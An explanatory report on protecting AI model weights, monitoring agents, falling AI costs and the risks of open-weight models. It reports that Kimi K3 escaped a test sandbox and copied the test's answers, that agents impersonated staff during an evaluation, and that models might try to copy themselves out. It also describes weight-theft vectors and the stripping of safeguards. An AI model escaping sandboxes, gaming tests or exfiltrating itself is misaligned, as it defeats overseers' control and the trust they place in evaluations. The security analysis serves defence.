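# Access controls on AI model weights and monitoring of AI agents: protection, misuse and privacy

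## What are model weights and agent telemetry, and why are controls on them dual-use?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights file can run and alter the model. Agent telemetry is the data recorded about an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools and running programs. It includes the requests the agent received, the steps it took and the results of those steps.

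Developers restrict access to weights to prevent theft and misuse. They and their customers read agents' telemetry records to catch agents that do damage and people who use agents to cause it. Both controls can also hurt people. A company or government that decides who may have a powerful model can shut out users with good reasons to want it, and whoever reads an agent's records learns a lot about the person who gave the agent its work. Running a capable model has become much cheaper since 2022, which has made both the protection and the abuse easier.

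### Holding a model and using one

Software cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, from PYMNTS, describes these as small chunks, usually a few letters or a short word each. To write an answer, a computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers and uses the weights in many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each token of the answer requires another pass through the model, so companies price their models by the million tokens.

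During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights are then a file like any other, though its size varies widely between models. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had 540 billion parameters (roughly, weights). By 2024, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion had passed the same mark. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the larger model takes up about a terabyte and the smaller one under eight gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

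Someone who uses a model through a website or a programming interface sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse a request, change the model or close the account. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, as often as their hardware allows, and can train it further, including to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, therefore recommends that organisations encrypt weights, keep them on secure servers and give access only to authorised staff. RAND is also concerned about alteration, because an intruder who can change the weights can degrade the model for everyone who relies on it.

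Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the weights of a closed model stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has chosen. In its 2024 report on open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that had released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. A model can also be open at one stage and closed at another. NTIA pointed out that a company can customise an open base model and sell the result as a closed consumer product.

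### Agents and the records they leave

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act as well as answer, because a surrounding program passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may search the project's files, edit two of them, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each model call and tool call leaves a log entry, and the linked entries for one task, in order, form a trace.

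Agents can also act on other people's systems. Epoch AI's *Publications* list describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation (a test of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend). No private data leaked. An organisation in that position wants to know what the agents did and who instructed them, and a trace is an obvious place to look.

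RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* gives the security case for keeping such records: effective monitoring lets an organisation detect patterns of misuse and near misses. But it also lists tasks monitoring must handle that go well beyond security, including tying an agent's output to business measures such as cost savings and evaluating how well people and AI work together. An employer probably could not evaluate how well they work together without recording the people too.

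### Possession, use and sight

Controlling access to AI can mean controlling who has a model's weights, who can use the model, or who can see its activity. Arguments about "access" often fail to distinguish between these.

A developer protects people by restricting access to model weights when a criminal gang would otherwise copy them and strip out the safeguards. The same restriction does harm if a dominant company cites security to keep weights from competitors and critics who pose no particular danger. Those who would lose include small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals, all of whom NTIA (2024) listed among the beneficiaries of open weights.

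Control over use determines who may send requests to a running model and which requests it will answer. Most people would want a provider to close an account after repeated requests for help with ransomware. The provider could use the same control to close the account of a newspaper that is investigating it, or of an opposition party that a ministry dislikes.

Sight means being able to read the record of what the model or agent did. Suppose a security team searches a company's traces and finds an agent sending the customer database to an unknown address. A manager could use the same search tool and traces to look for employees who had asked an agent about unions, pregnancy or a new job. Some products on the market already serve both purposes. RAND's list of monitoring tools includes Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management, a product for spotting risky behaviour by an organisation's own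 staff, alongside software for tracking the performance of AI applications.

The same party does not always hold all of these powers. The provider of a closed model usually does. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also has all of them, which gives privacy to a lawyer with confidential files but also to a fraudster. When a business rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, the cloud company can cut off the business and may be able to read its traffic, even though anyone can possess the weights. If somebody steals the weights of a closed model, the developer keeps its own copy but cannot control how the thief uses the model or see what the model does. A rule about one of these powers may therefore not affect the others.

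### Two meanings of dual-use

In export law, an item is dual-use if it can be used for both civil and military purposes. States require licences to export some dual-use goods, software and technology, such as precision machine tools and encryption software.

The wider meaning of "dual-use" covers anything that people can use both to protect and to harm, whether or not the use is military. A hospital's security staff and an extortion gang are both civilians, and both might ask a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. American policy has used the word in a sense close to this one. NTIA took the phrase "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) The order defined these models by their serious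 risks to security, the economy or public health, and it left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The *AI Index* reports that the models able to score 60% on one knowledge test have shrunk, which suggests that a size cut-off becomes outdated, although that score is far from showing a dangerous capability.

NTIA also wanted to count only the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. This comparison is useful for any dual-use technology, including controls. A log adds little to the danger of surveillance if it holds only what an employer could already see in its email system, but a log of every question an employee asked an agent may add a great deal.

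The controls themselves are dual-use in the wider sense, because a lock, an account ban or a log search works the same way whatever the operator's motive. Whether using a control is protection or abuse depends on who operates it, for what purpose, and who can hold the operator to account.

### How fast the price is falling

The best-known figure for the fall in AI prices starts with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, matched its score of 64.8% on the MMLU benchmark for $0.07 per million tokens, a reduction of more than 280-fold. Stanford HAI gives the interval as about 18 months, but the dates are 23 months apart, so the price fell roughly twentyfold a year. If anything, the comparison understates the fall, because Epoch AI records a score of 75% for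 the cheaper model.

Epoch AI made the same kind of comparison in 2025 for a range of scores on each of six benchmarks (standard tests). For each score, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time, using the models that reached that score at a new low price. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For data from January 2024 onward, the median was 200-fold.

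A price per token can mislead, however. Reasoning models write out long stretches of working before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still run up a large bill. Epoch AI left them out for this reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole test instead, multiplying the tokens each model used by what they cost. They then estimated

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

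where t is time and the logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to get. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. For models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, it came to a fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

That is far below Epoch AI's median. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they counted tokens, started later and so missed the market's first rush, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The token count may matter least, since Epoch AI had found that the cost of running whole tests fell at rates similar to the price per token.

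They also found that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable at any given date, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as older capabilities quickly got cheaper. Costs rose because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. They cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Epoch AI's more recent work also measures what a task costs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this is four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing fell. In one of its examples, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in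 PhD-level science, at an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, according to figures from the same research cited in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

The fall in AI costs seems to be slowing. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* that Epoch AI found costs across its five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Even a steady 32% a quarter would make a task nearly five times cheaper each year. The comparisons with older technologies deserve some caution because, according to *The price of AI is crashing* in Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI extrapolated its figures for the years before 2023.

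Zhu (2026) gives the most sceptical estimate in *The Price of Intelligence*, using the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers. Adjusted for quality, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months. Zhu's data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, though they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's result. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Zhu's index averages over the whole market, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. Epoch AI's approach fits the question of access better, because someone who wants a particular task done, whether benign or harmful, will look for the cheapest model that can do it.

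Zhu's other worry, that benchmark questions have leaked into training data, is harder to dismiss. Some probably have, and dropping the suspect tests can shrink the estimated fall considerably. A cheap model that matches an older, expensive one on a benchmark may not match it on real work.

### Why cheapness cuts both ways

Even the slower estimates mean that many more people can afford a given capability each year. Small firms can use it to check their code for weaknesses, and attackers can use it to search the same code for a way in. Part of the saving reaches people who run the weights on their own machines. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods alone cut the cost of a given capability about 3-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and using open-weight models to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins.

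It is less clear whether lower prices push people towards open weights or away from them. Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. If he is right, much of the world's AI use will keep passing through services that can refuse requests and keep records. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up much of the low-cost and mid-cost range in November 2025, and that they trail the frontier by a few months to a year.

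Reading logs gets cheaper for the same reason, since a model can do it. Running a billion tokens of agent records through a model would have cost $20,000 at the 2022 price and $70 at the 2024 price. A small hospital could now afford to check every trace for signs of an intruder, as could a small employer looking for signs of disloyalty. There will also be more logs to read. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity available for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

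## How can model weights be stolen, and what does it take to protect them?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites a Meta language model that leaked in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

Weights are worth stealing because they are the product of expensive training. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and falling prices have since made stolen weights cheaper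 to use.

Defenders have some advantages. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, so copying them is slow and easy to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the weight file.

### The ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or kinds of technique that could help someone reach and copy the weights. It included a technique if attackers had demonstrably used it or, for newer and more secretive techniques, if enough of its experts vouched for it.

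The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. An attacker may run unauthorised code on the company's machines, steal someone's login, break the access-control system itself, or bypass it by finding a carelessly stored copy of the weights. Attackers can also break into a building, listen in on a network or on stray signals from equipment, tamper with software or hardware the company buys, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. The ninth category is specific to AI and includes attacks on machine-learning software and attempts to copy a model through its answers.

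Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Encryption will not help if an employee with the right permissions takes a bribe, and careful vetting of staff will not help if the company has left an old server open to the internet. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They largely agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed about what the strongest can do. They also agreed that nobody knows how well the AI-specific attacks work. The published record probably understates the danger, since several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

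### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation, and matches each class with a security level. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Size of one operation | Some of what the developer adds |
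|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with real access | Few central copies, hardened interfaces, approval by several people |
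| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

RAND had its experts score how feasible each attack technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, to decide which measures belong at which level. A defence against a technique first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that technique. Eight of the 38 techniques are probably infeasible for all attackers less capable than the state agencies, so a company that worries only about criminals can skip defending against them.

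The budgets understate what states can do, because an intelligence agency can reuse tools and access it has built up over decades. The same attack would cost a newcomer much more. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. Weights are much harder to protect from a developer's own government if that government is willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

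SL3 is the first security level meant to protect against insiders. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks for a company that has stopped at SL2.

### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies, because one forgotten copy on a weaker system can make the protections on all the others useless. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another server as long as the company keeps track of the copies. At SL3, the company holds the weights in a few central places, and anyone who wants another full copy, perhaps for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

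Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. All of them must renew their permissions periodically. The experts disagreed sharply over such numbers. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

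Two-person approval protects against an insider with access, because a bribed engineer has to recruit or fool a colleague. At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights, and the system must not let anyone skip this step.

A hardened interface lets people use the weights without reading them, as customers of an online service already do. Researchers who want to fine-tune the model need more than text answers, so RAND describes an interface through which they can pass data into one end of the model and take results from the other, without seeing the numbers in between. The designers have to consider what someone could do with many requests, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time lets anyone who calls it often enough copy the whole file.

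Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. But a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the machine could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in hardware-protected memory designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly backed it as the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

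*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. It identifies security gaps that remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attack. An intruder might also be able to get data out by combining several operations that are each authorised on their own.

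Any of these defences can fail, so RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### How quickly could the file leave?

A developer can also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, an intruder could copy it in 8,400 seconds, or about 2 hours 20 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 97 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

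One of RAND's options for SL3 limits total output in a year to less than 1% of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take more than a century. For the model in this example, that limit averages about 2,700 bits a second, some 375 times slower than the megabit connection.

RAND is this strict because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, and a 4-bit copy would take 49 days to send over the megabit connection. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take only 12 days to send. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the file were no more than a tenth of its real size.

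The limit is most reliable when hardware enforces it, because an intruder who controls the software still cannot raise it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a hardware cap as the last line of defence, which should hold even if nobody detects the intruder. It should also hold against an AI model that tries to copy itself out, which they regard as a kind of insider threat.

However, a cap on a network connection does not stop someone from walking out with a drive or stealing a copy from another building. It also works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls where it does not hold.

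The assumption is weaker for busy public services and small models. At roughly four bytes a token, a connection of one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A popular chatbot needs far more capacity. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, the size of one that passed the MMLU mark in 2024, could be copied out over the same connection in under nine hours at 8 bits per weight. RAND concedes that limits on output may no longer be workable if models that small acquire dangerous capabilities.

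RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right about different systems. A research cluster that returns short results can operate under a tight cap much more easily than a server that answers the public.

### Copying a model through its answers

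Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights file. The distiller sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model has its own weights and may not match the original everywhere, but it can gain valuable skills at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. RAND counts distillation as an attack vector when outsiders do it without permission.

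In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

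At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers would be about 64 gigabytes of text. That is 6% of the size of the example model's weights, and all of it would have been sent as ordinary replies to customers. A cap on outgoing data meant to prevent theft of the weights would stop distillation only if it were tight enough to cripple the service.

The counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and the company holds most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, so they cannot easily check how Anthropic distinguished a distiller from a large customer with repetitive requests, or how it worked out who was behind each account. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, though none of this makes the accusation wrong.

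A developer that wants to catch distillation has to monitor its customers closely. At SL3, RAND recommends looking for unusual volumes and patterns of queries, both in each user's full history and across all users at a given time, because a distiller can spread the work over many accounts. The provider then blocks the answers or suspends the account. This monitoring protects the model but reduces the privacy of everyone else who uses it, and the provider may block or suspend a customer whose workload is unusual but honest.

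### Leaks of know-how

A developer also has to protect what its employees know, including algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and adapted the 2024 framework to cover these insights.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, while a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. But such a group can use the method in every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

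They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. The biggest difference from weights is that an insight has no single location. It may be in source code, on a slide, in a chat message and in the heads of a dozen people. Some of the most important insights fit into a few sentences, so a spy might learn one from an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

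The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower security levels, this just means sharing sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the levels meant to withstand states, the suggested measures also affect employees' private lives, and include reviews of their social media posts, travel restrictions and a duty to report relationships. The highest level adds living quarters on site.

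A company that adopted all of this would know a great deal about its staff, including anyone thinking of exposing its misconduct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from the second level upwards. This protection becomes more important as the company monitors its staff more closely.

### From a framework to something outsiders can check

RAND did not intend its 2024 benchmarks as a complete standard, and it said that judging whether a real system meets a given level is challenging and even controversial. In 2026 it proposed a standard for the middle of the scale in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. The standard contains 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company should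 be able to introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

Many organisations already use the NIST catalogue, so they can see what they would have to add to meet the standard. The standard covers theft by organised crime and insiders, but a developer that met all of it could still lose its weights to a leading intelligence agency.

SL5 is much further away. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. They would keep the weights in enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connections.

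That is hard to reconcile with selling access to a model over the internet. Their main example, however, is a company that is close to automating its AI research and gets more value from using its best models internally than from serving customers. Even then, they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Chipmakers need years to add the necessary security features, so a company that starts only when it needs SL5 will be too late.

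When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person authorisation and limits on outbound bandwidth. The controls were aimed mainly at attackers without state resources, and Anthropic did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders. That scope is narrower than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders.

Outsiders can do little to check such statements. They can compare a company's list of controls with RAND's, but they cannot tell from a list whether the controls work, and a company that published enough detail to prove it would also help attackers. The practical solution is to have an inspector review the details in confidence. RAND expects an accredited outside firm to test a developer's systems at SL2 and above, although the public may never see the results.

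Government security standards could give inspectors specific things to check. *AI Integrity* (2026) urges NIST to write such standards for frontier developers, including checks that nobody has altered the weights, but it would keep them voluntary, so a developer could still refuse an inspection. In a separate study, RAND looks at how regulators enforce security standards in high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

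### What the law requires

European and Californian law both require large developers to address the security of their weights, but neither sets one of RAND's levels as the minimum. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

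The EU's voluntary code of practice makes that phrase more specific. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to withstand, and these must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing. That is roughly RAND's third class. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little.

The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information may matter most at first, because a regulator can hardly judge whether protection is "adequate" without knowing what the company has done.

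California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A company could comply with a modest plan if it described the plan honestly and kept to it.

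The state's reporting rule is also narrow. It treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft might have no duty to report it on that ground until someone had been harmed.

### What strong security costs

Tight security slows down research, and it can keep out the people who check a developer's work. RAND accepts that much of the software researchers use to debug models or study their inner workings needs full access to the weights, and so would not meet any of its options for SL3. The burden on research rises steeply at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to a single building and use encrypted drives to send out anything too large for the outbound limit. They admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

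Nobody proposes such measures for every model. Thiergart and colleagues would put only the most capable models in enclaves and let lower-risk ones run outside. RAND also thinks that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict. One of its suggestions is to let up to 50 approved researchers run any code on the weights and take out a gigabyte of results a month. That is about 30 times what someone could read in a month without sleeping, using RAND's figure of 100 bits a second for human reading speed.

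The allowance does carry some risk, because all 50 researchers working together, or an intruder who took over all their accounts, could remove a 4-bit copy of the example model in ten and a half months. But this theft is much harder to organise and hide than copying the model once to a portable drive.

At SL3, RAND would bar third-party services from accessing the weights, but outside evaluators could still test how a model behaves, because that only requires sending it prompts and reading the answers. Evaluators need more access to examine a model's inner workings, or to retrain it to see what it can do without its refusals. They could do both kinds of research on the developer's own machines, in the enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

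If a company already has an interface that lets its own researchers work on a model without being able to copy the weights, security is a weak reason to refuse outside researchers who want to do the same work.

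## What can still be controlled once capable weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal. It also can no longer cut off users or see what they do, because it can do both only when requests pass through its own machines.

A closed provider can act on misuse it detects. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and would probably never have known about the activity.

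These losses are permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer that finds a flaw after release can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has already shown a flaw of this kind. An American firm, Frontier Security, was testing it in a sandbox that should have had no internet access. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the model found a gap in the set-up, reached a public website and copied the answers to the test. The model did no damage, but Moonshot can correct this behaviour only in later models.

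### How far behind are the open models?

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the organisation's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

The lag of any single open model is much less certain than the average lag. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scores 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, and the top of that range exceeds the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which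 open models trailed by about seven months.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber skills. It compared two leading Chinese models with the earlier closed models that performed most like them. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

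AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because in the simulated network V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber work.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model on this test, ahead of GLM-5.2.

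*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurements, from December. It defines an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on a general index and the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

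Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column about Kimi K3, compares benchmarks to take-home tests, on which it is fairly easy to cheat, and describes a pattern of Chinese models doing better on benchmarks than in use. If that is right, the true lag is longer than Raschka's figure. This objection applies less to AISI's cyber results, since AISI ran the tests itself.

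### How much time does a restriction buy?

Restricting a closed model mostly delays misuse, because it keeps a dangerous capability from people who would abuse it only until somebody publishes a model that can do the same. According to the estimates above, that happens two to seven months after the closed model's public release.

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network with hardened defences in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $429 for the first model and $168 for the second. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, one with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. An organisation that read AISI's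 report the day it came out would have one to four months to prepare.

This is only a projection, because the lag describes gaps that open models have already closed. In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber skills it had seen in April in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Three months after that jump, Kimi K3 was still far behind on ExploitBench. By November, Moonshot claimed 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, according to a table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is close to the American average in July, though the two figures come from different testers and may not be comparable. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

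The delay can also be longer than the published lag. Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that lets defenders use a model before its general release gives them that extra time.

### How well do built-in safeguards survive?

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals are easy to remove.

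In May 2026, the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI safety group, and removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (article also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). In the tests, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The newspaper reported that people had already made thousands of such models. CBS News later found more than 8,000 listed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

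Answers to dangerous questions are not always correct or useful, and Llama 3.3 was well behind the frontier when it was tested. The result is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about the harm that followed. For hacking, removing the safeguards may not be necessary. AISI and CAISI found that an unaltered Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work, and AISI had little trouble with refusals from the two models it tested earlier.

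### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. The White House had just suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Google and OpenAI signed a day after the letter appeared, and it had 235 signatories by that weekend, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Anthropic did not sign.

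The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but denied that prohibition was the right response. They argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* also quotes their economic argument that open weights strengthen competition, which stops the gains from AI ending up "in a few hands".

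Many of the signatories would profit from this. RedMonk notes that Nvidia publishes open models to help sell its hardware. But their customers benefit too. The European bank Revolut reported that its coding costs fell 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. AISI, which worries about open weights more than the signatories do, also lists advantages: people can run the models without sending data to a provider, and no company can change or withdraw a model they depend on.

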